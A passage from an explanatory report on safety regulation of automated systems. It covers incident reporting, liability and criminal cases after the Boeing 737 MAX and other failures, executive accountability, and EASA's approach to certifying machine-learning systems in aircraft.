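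L104 was part of a modification that Airbus labelled "Safety Beyond Standard". An update meant to improve safety can therefore introduce a serious hazard, which is a reason not to treat software changes as minor by default.

### Confidential reports

Mandatory reports cover events that someone recognises as serious and is willing to admit. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

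The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database.

Pilots also get limited immunity. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licences for a violation if:

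- it was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years;
- they reported it to NASA within ten days.

The FAA may still record the violation, and the scheme does not bind employers or courts. Excluding accidents is reasonable, since investigators will examine those anyway, but it gives the least protection to the people who face the most serious consequences. The reports also cannot show how common a problem is. If pilots report 20 of 100 errors one year and 30 of 50 the next, the number of reports rises by half even though there were half as many errors.

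### Reports from plants and exchanges

An American chemical plant must start investigating within 48 hours of any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. It must keep the report for five years but need not share it with other plants, so staff at one refinery may learn nothing from a near miss at another.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which began work in 1998, investigates major accidents independently and publishes its findings. Like the NTSB, it cannot fine anyone or order changes. In 2006 it recommended that the workplace regulator, OSHA, adopt a standard for combustible dust in general industry. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. OSHA began work on a standard in 2009 and dropped it in 2017.

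In 2025 the White House proposed closing the board, arguing that it duplicated work by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency. Those agencies can investigate accidents, but they are less likely to conclude that their own rules were at fault.

Regulators could seldom issue an equivalent of the A320 directive for industrial plants, even if they wanted to. Such a directive is practical in aviation because thousands of aircraft share one design and their owners are on record. But two refineries may use the same valve for different purposes, and no regulator has a list of every plant that installed it.

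In finance, the nearest equivalent to mandatory incident reporting is the SEC's Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (SCI). The SEC adopted it in 2014, replacing the voluntary reviews that followed the 1987 crash. Exchanges, clearing houses and the larger alternative trading venues must tell the SEC immediately about a significant systems failure, intrusion or compliance fault, send a written notice within 24 hours and follow it with a final report. They report trivial disruptions and material system changes every quarter.

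The regulation does not cover most brokers, so a failure like Knight's would not normally trigger a report. In 2023 the SEC proposed including the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers investment firms and requires a first notice of a major computer incident within a day. Under both regimes, firms give details mainly to regulators and affected customers, so engineers at other firms cannot study them as pilots can study NASA's database.

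### Whether reporting prevents accidents

Flying became much safer as these systems grew. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint US government and industry body, reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Airlines also introduced better terrain warnings, engines and simulators in those years, so the fall does not show how much reporting helped.

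Researchers also cannot cleanly separate the effect of technology from that of accident investigation, because accident reports help determine which technology airlines install. The TWA crash of 1974 led the FAA to require ground-proximity warnings and also prompted the confidential reporting scheme. A study that credited the benefit of those warnings entirely to engineering would understate the value of investigation.

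*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that American airlines between 1990 and 2007 improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of danger. The study compares each airline with itself over time, which accounts for lasting differences between airlines but not for every change in their equipment or routes.

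The study measured learning from events and did not test the effect of any reporting scheme, but it suggests that collecting reports achieves little unless someone recognises the dangerous ones. The A320 upset injured 22 people, so it was hard to overlook. The same fault might have drawn much less attention if the aircraft had dropped 100 feet with everyone strapped in.

### Why finance has no accident investigator

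Finance has had temporary investigations, such as the Brady task force after the 1987 crash, but no permanent body that examines market failures without also regulating or punishing firms. In 2011, Fielding, Lo and Yang proposed the NTSB as a model for finance.

The gap exists partly because failures in financial markets seldom kill anyone, so the public pressure that sustains the NTSB is missing. Firms also want to keep their trading programs secret from competitors. And because the regulator that investigates a failure can also bring charges, a firm's lawyers have good reason to limit what its engineers disclose.

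Market failures are also harder to reconstruct. Investigators can test a computer from a damaged aircraft, but they cannot rerun a market without one seller to see what would have changed. The official report on the flash crash missed Navinder Sarao's false orders, and prosecutors charged him more than four years after it came out. An independent body might have missed them too, but it would have had no rules of its own to defend.

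Such a body would need records of orders from every trading venue. American regulators now have a database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, that records orders in shares and options. It does not cover futures, where the flash crash began.

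## Assigning liability and penalties

Accident investigators avoid assigning blame and leave that to courts and regulators. When an automated system causes harm, they may require the operating company, the manufacturer, an executive, the operator or the state to pay, depending on the legal rule.

Under negligence, the victim has to prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $100 million explosion:

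0.001 × $100,000,000 = $100,000 a year

Under Hand's test, an owner is negligent for going without a trip that would prevent the explosion and costs $40,000 a year. If the trip costs $150,000 a year, the owner is not negligent, and the neighbours bear their own losses.

Under strict liability, the owner pays whether or not it was negligent. Victims do not have to prove which precautions were available, which helps them when the evidence is in a company's software and internal files. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, usually without proof of negligence. When the alleged defect is in the design, however, American courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible, which reintroduces something like Hand's test for negligence.

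A regulatory penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, punishes someone for breaking a rule. It can apply even if nobody suffered harm, and fines do not normally go to the victims.

### One crash under several rules

The families of the 157 people who died when MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019 could claim first against the airline. The flight was international, so the Montreal Convention of 1999 governed these claims. The Convention required the airline to pay each family's proven losses up to 113,100 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), about $157,000 at the time, even if the airline was not at fault. Its only defence was that the passenger had contributed to the harm. The limit has since risen to 151,880 special drawing rights.

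Above the limit, the airline escapes liability only if it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. If a court valued a family's loss at $3 million, Ethiopian would have owed the first $157,000 regardless, and the other $2.84 million unless it could prove one of these defences. It could have blamed MCAS, but its crew had left the engines near take-off thrust, so it might have struggled to prove that someone else was solely to blame.

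The Convention bars punitive damages. But it allows much higher compensation than the Warsaw Convention of 1929, which capped most claims at about $8,300. Regulations set compensation for each victim of the 1965 Vanguard crash in London at £3,000, which was worth almost the same.

The families could also sue Boeing, which the Convention's rules did not protect. Under American law they could have argued that a feasible design, in which MCAS compared both vanes, would have prevented the crash. FAA certification is evidence in a manufacturer's favour but not usually a complete defence. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensation, so the families did not need to prove a defect, and they agreed not to seek punitive damages.

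Juries therefore only had to decide the amount of damages. The first, in November 2025, awarded one family more than $28 million. BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026) reports two more verdicts, of $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August. Most families settled on undisclosed terms, so these awards may not be typical. Boeing may not bear the whole cost, as Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row* describes an arbitration over insurance cover for the crash.

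The American government is largely immune from claims that it certified an aircraft carelessly. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that families and an airline could not sue the FAA over its approval of a Boeing 707 that had caught fire, because deciding how closely to check a manufacturer is a policy choice. The FAA, which delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX, therefore faced little risk from victims' lawsuits.

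### The criminal case against Boeing

American federal law has no general crime of corporate manslaughter. Prosecutors instead charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The case lasted more than five years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors file the charge but agree to suspend it while Boeing meets certain conditions (a deferred prosecution agreement) |
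| May 2024 | The Justice Department finds that Boeing has broken the agreement |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea deal |
| May 2025 | The department agrees to drop the charge (a non-prosecution agreement) |
| November 2025 | O'Connor reluctantly dismisses the case |
| March 2026 | An appeals court rejects the families' challenge |
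| May 2026 | The appeals court refuses to rehear it |

Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion in 2021, but less than a tenth of this was a penalty. *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge* (Levin, 2021) lists $1.77 billion for airlines and other customers, $500 million for crash victims' families, and a penalty of $243.6 million. Boeing would probably have owed its customers much of the $1.77 billion anyway.

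The department negotiated this deal without consulting the families because it wrongly believed that they were not legally victims of the fraud. In January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX. The department later found that Boeing had failed to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. That failure was separate from the missing bolts, but it also suggests that the threat of prosecution had not changed the company enough.

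The proposed guilty plea included another $243.6 million fine, at least $455 million of spending on compliance and safety, and an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024). O'Connor rejected it partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. In the agreement that replaced it, Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant. The company promised to pay and invest more than $1.1 billion, including $445 million for the families (Fortune, 2025). The new fine made up $243.6 million of this total.

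Judge O'Connor wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the government's agreement with Boeing failed to secure the accountability needed to protect passengers. He called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. But precedent required him to presume that prosecutors were acting in good faith, and he could not refuse to dismiss the case simply because he disagreed with them.

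The families then asked a higher court to set the agreement aside. The Fifth Circuit found in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had adequately consulted the families about the 2025 agreement, and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. It also noted that prosecutors could revive the charge if Boeing broke the agreement. The court later declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

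Boeing's two fines total $487.2 million, about 2.4 per cent of the more than $20 billion that the grounding cost it. A conviction would have added little financially, but it would have given the families a formal finding of guilt and probably a stronger monitor, which explains why some fought for a trial even after receiving compensation.

French law lets prosecutors charge a company with involuntary manslaughter. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus over the loss of flight 447 and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airbus earns about that much revenue every two minutes. The verdict reversed a 2023 acquittal, and the legal battle, already 17 years old, was expected to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009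 Atlantic Crash* (2026). In September a Paris court imposed the same fine on the airline Swiftair for a 2014 crash that killed 116 people, as franceguyane.fr's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports. Such fines can hardly deter a large company, although a conviction may still damage its reputation.

### Knight's penalty and Knight's loss

Knight Capital's faulty router cost it more than $460 million in 2012. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the Market Access Rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

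The penalty was 2.6 per cent of the loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger incentive to improve their controls. But the prospect of such a loss had not made Knight careful. If its managers had put the chance of such a fault at 1 in 1,000 a year, they would have expected it to cost an average of $460,000 a year in trading losses and $12,000 in penalties. If inspectors had instead found the missing controls one year in 20 and fined Knight $12 million each time, the expected cost would have been $600,000 a year, whatever the managers believed about their software. A modest fine can therefore deter more than a ruinous loss if regulators impose it before anything goes wrong.

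Penalties are also more useful when someone other than the firm bears the harm. Citigroup lost $48 million on its mistaken share sale in 2022, and investors who sold during the brief fall in European share prices also lost money. In 2024 the two British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million (about $78 million at the time). Unlike Knight, Citigroup paid more in fines than it had lost on the trades.

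A firm also cannot lose more than it owns. Knight survived only because investors put in $400 million within days. A broker with $50 million of capital has little financial reason to guard against a $1 billion loss more carefully than a $100 million one, because either would bankrupt it. Capital requirements and hard limits on exposure address this problem better than a larger fine, which a bankrupt firm could not pay.

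### Making executives answerable

Fines on a company fall mainly on its shareholders, who rarely know how its software works. Regulators have therefore tried to give senior managers a personal stake. The Market Access Rule, for example, requires brokers' chief executives to certify each year that their firms' controls comply with the rule. The SEC found that Knight's certification for 2012 did not state this, but it charged the firm and not the chief executive.

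Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most financial firms by the end of 2019. Regulators must approve the most senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they prove that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also certify each year that certain other staff, including those who approve or monitor trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs.

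Regulators have used the regime to fine at least one executive over a computer failure. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB properly assessed whether its main supplier was ready. The case is a good example of how the regime should work, because it concerned a specific decision that was Abarca's to make.

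It is harder to tell whether the regime has changed behaviour generally. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95 per cent of firms said that it had a positive effect on individuals, but the PRA supervises these firms, which may have influenced their answers.

In *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety*, published in The Regulatory Review, Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese proposed extending executive certification to aircraft makers. Their model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives of listed American companies to certify their accounts and financial controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false statement risks up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. They argue that a chief executive who cannot check every test can still choose capable people and oversee the controls. They cite a 2006 survey in which 68 per cent of auditors said that certification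 had improved financial reporting. The survey is only modest evidence, because it records the opinions of auditors, whose profession gained work from the Act.

A rule that punishes only knowing falsehoods would probably not have caught the problem with MCAS. Boeing's ten-second simulator result stayed with lower-level staff, and a chief executive who had never heard of it could honestly have certified the design as safe. The British test of reasonable steps suits this case better, because regulators could ask why the result had not reached senior management. Since 2024 the FAA has required large aircraft makers to set up a safety management system with a named "accountable executive". This makes one person clearly responsible but does not require them to certify a design's safety under threat of prison.

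Boeing's leaders have paid little themselves. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, left with about $62 million in pension and share awards. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that he had misled investors about the MAX, without admitting or denying the findings. Shareholders who sued the directors over the crashes won $237.5 million for the company, but insurers paid it. A Delaware court has since dismissed a similar suit over the problems behind the Alaska Airlines blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. Investors who claim that Boeing overstated its commitment to safety before the blowout also lost the right to sue as a group, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

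### Nuclear plants

Most countries with nuclear power use strict liability for reactor accidents and channel it to the company that runs the plant. Victims do not have to prove fault or work out whether a designer, a valve maker or a control-room operator made the mistake. In return, most of these countries cap what the company must pay.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 works slightly differently. Other companies can still be legally liable, but the plant's insurance covers them too. Each site must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every reactor in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. With 95 reactors:

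$500 million + (95 × $166 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

Above this, Congress has promised to consider further compensation. In 2024 it extended the Act to 2065.

Sharing the cost gives every owner a reason to care about the others' safety, which may help explain why the industry inspects its own plants. But the cap may be too low. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion (more than $60 billion). Japan does not cap liability, but the plant's owner, TEPCO, could not pay that much and relied on government support. Even without a cap, a company can pay only what its assets allow, and the state bears much of the remaining risk under either system.

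Channelling also weakens suppliers' incentive to make safe equipment. The company that designs a misleading control panel may owe the victims nothing, although it could lose future orders. In 2010, India instead let plant operators recover compensation from suppliers of defective equipment. American reactor makers stayed away, partly for this reason, and India removed the provision in December 2025. Nuclear regulators can make up for the weaker incentive by checking suppliers' designs closely, but this adds to their work.

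### When operators take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human often takes the blame for an automated system's failure, even if that person had little control over the system. She compares the person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France 447, where early accounts stressed operators' errors more than the displays, training and automation that made those errors likely.

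In March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that the driver had been watching her phone, but also that Uber had not adequately supervised its drivers or guarded against inattention. Bainbridge had predicted decades earlier that people monitoring automated systems would become inattentive.

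One objection is that operators sometimes have meaningful control. The Uber driver could have watched the road, and a rule that always excused the operator would remove a reason to pay attention. A fair test would compare the blame with what the operator could have done, using the earlier conditions of time, information, skill and authority.

Court decisions have also not consistently followed Elish's pattern. The French court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for flight 447, according to AFP, although the pilots had stalled the aircraft. The only Boeing employee to stand trial over the MAX, a mid-level technical pilot, argued that he was a scapegoat for the company's culture, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. O'Connor wrote in a footnote to his 2025 order that the government's own case against Boeing supported that argument. Still, prosecutors tried none of the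 technical pilot's superiors, and the French court shifted the blame from flight 447's pilots 17 years after their deaths.

Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. Liu and Du (2022) found that people assigned more blame when automation caused a crash than when a human caused the same crash. These results are compatible, because people may judge machines harshly when they fail alone but shift the blame when a person is available. Elish's concern seems best supported when a person is put beside the machine as a safeguard, which is what regulators most often do.

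### Software as a product in the EU

The EU has had strict product liability since 1985, but it was unclear whether software supplied on its own counted as a product. A directive adopted in 2024 covers all software except free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they were harmed and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the claimant proves that the product broke a mandatory safety rule. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely.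 A certificate of compliance does not by itself defeat a claim. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to supply a safety update while the product is under its control.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it does not cover lost money. This makes its effect very uneven across the three sectors:

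- An injured air passenger could claim against the company that wrote a faulty flight-control program.
- An investor could not use it to recover losses caused by a faulty trading program.
- A refinery owner could not use it for damage to the refinery, but an injured neighbour could claim.
- It excludes nuclear accidents that international liability conventions already cover.

National parliaments have to turn the directive into law, and some are late. Germany's new law applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until parliament passes one, Austrians generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Even where the new law is ready, the old rules will apply for decades to aircraft and plant equipment already in service,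 unless the aircraft or equipment is substantially modified.

### Whether liability makes systems safer

Small aircraft offer one of the few good tests of how liability affects manufacturers, because Congress suddenly reduced it. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 general-aviation aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, a decline they blamed on lawsuits over old aircraft. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against the maker of an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft was 18 years old, unless it was in scheduled passenger service. Each new part has its own 18-year period. After the Act passed, Cessna resumed making piston-engined aircraft, which it had stopped in 1986, and total American deliveries reached about 2,800 in 2000, although a strong economy also helped.

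Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent when an aircraft passed the age limit, after which its owner could no longer sue the maker. If liability had been keeping these aircraft safe, accidents should have increased. Owners who could no longer sue appear to have taken more care. They flew less at night, filed more flight plans and retired some older aircraft.

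This is good evidence that a manufacturer's liability can make users less careful. It applies less to airliners, because passengers cannot make an airliner safer by being careful, and the 737 MAX's pilots could not guard against software they had never heard of. The study also concerns old aircraft whose designs the makers could no longer easily change, so it does not show what would happen if makers were free of liability for new ones.

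Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that market pressure and regulation already give makers of widely sold products strong reasons to make them safe. They estimated that delivering a dollar of compensation costs about a dollar in legal and administrative expenses. Boeing's $20 billion loss supports their point about market pressure, but the loss came after 346 people had died. A company's reputation protects customers only if they can learn of a danger before it harms someone.

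Lateness is also a weakness of liability. The last of the three verdicts came seven years after the Ethiopian crash, long after Boeing had repaired MCAS. Compensation still helps the families, and the prospect of paying it may make manufacturers more careful with their next design. But an engineer deciding in 2016 whether to report a worrying test result would have had more reason to think about the next deadline than about a jury verdict in 2026.

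Punishment can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. Danish air-traffic controllers had reported about 15 incidents a year, such as aircraft coming too close together. After Denmark introduced confidential reporting without punishment in 2001, they reported 980 in the first year. The number of incidents had surely not risen that much, so controllers had probably left most of them unreported for fear of punishment.

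Lawmakers can reduce this conflict by punishing concealment more severely than error. Under the 1994 Act, a manufacturer that knowingly hid relevant safety information from the FAA loses the protection of the 18-year limit and may face lawsuits for as long as the aircraft flies.

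## Approving systems that learn from data

In machine learning, engineers write a general formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and a training program adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. The engineers do not write the rules for turning inputs into outputs themselves. The most common formula is a neural network, which passes the input through successive layers of simple calculations. After training on enough photographs of airports, a network can find the runway in a new one, a task that nobody knows how to specify line by line.

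Neural networks break the chain of evidence behind DO-178C, aviation's software standard. In a conventional program, a reviewer can trace the requirement to ignore a sensor for half a second after start-up to the lines of code that implement it. In a neural network, no particular number represents the rule that a runway has two long parallel edges, so the reviewer has nothing to trace. Coverage analysis also fails, because every input exercises every part of a network to some degree, and a single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. No measurement of the code would reveal, for example, that the training photographs included no runways under snow.

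Engineers can still write requirements for the whole system, and once training ends the network is an ordinary program that multiplies and adds fixed numbers. The chain breaks only between these two points. Engineers can use existing standards to show that the aircraft's computer does the arithmetic correctly, but not that the numbers are the right ones. This gap is awkward because DO-178C seems to be best at ensuring that programs match their requirements.

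### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. The table combines the four levels in EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, with the finer divisions in the agency's March 2024 guidance.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Does not interact with it directly |
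| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive or analyse | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Decides and acts within a fixed division of tasks | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Works towards a shared goal, with a division of tasks that can change along the way | Oversees and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors, possibly from a distance, as a safeguard |
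| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

The design assurance level (DAL), which is separate from this level, reflects how much harm a failure could do. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a network that reads airport signs from camera images. Its developers designed it to inform the pilots and to meet DAL C, the grade for software whose failure would have major effects. They expected the same network to need DAL A or B if it fed a system that steered the aircraft by itself.

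In the 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially accept no network at DAL A or B, because it had little operating experience and no agreed way to meet some of the hardest objectives. It would accept networks that learn from unlabelled data only at DAL D. It also ruled out developing individual parts to a lower grade on the grounds that other parts of the system would catch their errors, a concession that designers use elsewhere. The guidance covers only "frozen" models, which stop learning before approval.

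### From operating domain to monitoring

In place of the missing links, EASA wants "learning assurance", evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) illustrates the steps with a runway detector, which finds the runway in camera images during an approach. The detector's developers allowed it to fail at most once in 10,000 approaches.

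The applicant starts by defining the operating domain, the conditions in which the system may be used. For a runway detector, these would include distance, angle, light, weather and the airports it may serve. EASA wants evidence that the data and tests leave no dangerous gaps in this domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking each one. Ten conditions with ten ranges each make ten billion boxes, so a million photographs would leave at least 99.99 per cent of them empty. Applicants therefore have to justify treating many boxes as equivalent. To do so, they must judge which differences affect the network's output, and these may not be the differences a person would consider important.

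The next step is to collect data that represent the domain and divide them into separate sets for training the network, choosing between versions and testing the result. People must label the images correctly. The detector's developers paid outside firms to mark the runway edges and checked a random sample of each batch. If they checked 300 labels and found no mistakes, then by the rule for failure-free tests they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the labels were wrong. But 1 per cent is a hundred times the detector's permitted failure rate, so testers could not rely on those labels alone to show that the detector met its target.

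Developers must record how they trained each version of a model, from the raw data to the final parameters. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers applicants to concentrate their evidence on the finished model and rely as little as possible on the training software. Engineers often convert a model before loading it into an aircraft, for example by rounding its parameters to save memory, and they must show that the conversion has not made it worse.

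Generalisation is how well the network performs on inputs it has not seen. EASA wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network might perform in service than in development. To support the detector's target with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure. They would need to count approaches rather than images, because images from one approach share the same runway, weather and light. A camera that takes ten images a second during a two-minute approach produces 1,200, so 25 approaches would yield 30,000 images but little evidence of how the detector would perform on other approaches.

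The developers trained the detector on every runway it would encounter, so it had to generalise only to new conditions at those runways. They called this "healthy overfitting". Data scientists normally try to stop a model from memorising its examples, but memorising runways is useful if the aircraft will never visit any others. This approach narrows the operating domain, and the airline would presumably need an updated model before flying to a new airport.

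A system is robust if its performance does not drop sharply when the input changes slightly or conditions are abnormal. A change too small for a person to notice can alter a neural network's output. Testers therefore add noise, blur and glare to images, and search for the changes that reduce performance the most.

Engineers and investigators need a detailed explanation of how the model reached a result, such as a map of the parts of an image that influenced it most. If the map shows that a runway detector was responding to the grass beside the runway, they have found a fault that a good test score might have hidden. Pilots need a much simpler explanation that they can use in seconds, such as a warning that the detector is unsure.

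After approval, the operating company has to record data and watch for declining performance or conditions outside the domain. The records also help accident investigators. According to EASA, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a certified system may not learn while in use, so the developer has to train any new version separately and introduce it as a controlled change.

These steps produce a great deal of evidence, but EASA accepts that they may not fully explain what a network will do. It therefore expects applicants to limit the harm the remaining uncertainty could cause.

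### A collision-avoidance table with a safety net

One way to do so is to add a conventional program that corrects the network. ACAS X, a family of systems for preventing mid-air collisions, uses a table computed in advance. For each combination of the two aircraft's positions and movements, the table lists a score for every possible instruction, such as "turn left" or "climb", and the system issues the one with the highest score.

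The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced horizontal version exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight-management computer has 512 megabytes of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). A neural network can reproduce the table in far less space, but it makes some mistakes, and a mistake could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

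The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, handled this in four steps:

1. They trained a network to reproduce the table.
2. They ran every entry in the table through the network.
3. They stored each entry that the network got wrong in a small table of exceptions, the safety net.
4. In use, the system consults the exceptions first and asks the network only if it finds no match.

The combined system agrees with the original table at every entry because the safety net stores the entries the network gets wrong. A better network only makes this list of exceptions shorter. If a table has 100 million entries and the network gets 97 per cent right, the safety net has to store 3 million. Networks with three to five inner layers of about 50 to 100 nodes gave the best balance. The combined system was nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more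 than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

Real aircraft also fly between the table's entries. A table might cover distances of 1,000 and 1,100 metres, and the network could give the right instruction at both but a wrong one at 1,050. The German researchers checked only the entries. An earlier study divided part of the horizontal problem into 304,000 boxes and used mathematical proof to check every point inside each one. To make this manageable, it fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one value of the time to closest approach. The new study also used simplified, open-source tables, while those for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger.

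The method works so well because the right answers already exist in a table that serves as a complete specification. Engineers can compare the network with the table exhaustively, so they need not trust the learning. No such table exists for every possible photograph of a runway, so a conventional monitor for a vision system can only check whether the answer is plausible, for instance by comparing the detected runway's position with a satellite fix. That check would catch an error in the runway's position but might not reveal that the system had missed a truck parked on it.

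### Unfinished aviation rules

No aviation authority has yet completed a general set of rules for machine learning.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA special condition SC-AI-01 | April 2022 | Final, for small aeroplanes |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | 2024 | Strategy, with no detailed rules |
| EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not published its replies by September |
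| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's second proposal | Not yet published in September 2026 | Will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation |
| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Target of 31 December 2026 | Draft |

EASA started with a single case, a manufacturer that wanted to put a neural network in a small aeroplane. The existing rules did not adequately cover explanation or ethics, so the agency wrote a special condition, as the FAA had done for the A320's fly-by-wire controls. The special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires applicants to meet the relevant objectives of EASA's concept paper, which makes that guidance a condition of approval for the project.

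The 2025 proposal would make such objectives general. It responds to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems apply to aviation through the aviation rules. EASA says that the proposal should maintain the current level of safety and could later extend to other areas of aviation. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the second proposal will adapt it to individual areas. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the draft concept paper goes further by adding Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

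The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that systems nobody can understand or track are unsuitable. At EASA's Level 2, the pilot may override the system at any time, but the agency also says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The override is a safeguard only if the pilot has the time and information to use it, which the research on reduced crews has already shown to be a problem.

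The industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. Its first edition will cover only frozen models that learned from labelled examples, up to DAL C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gave a target of June 2026 for the standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the end of December for the standard and June 2027 for the worked examples and other supporting documents.

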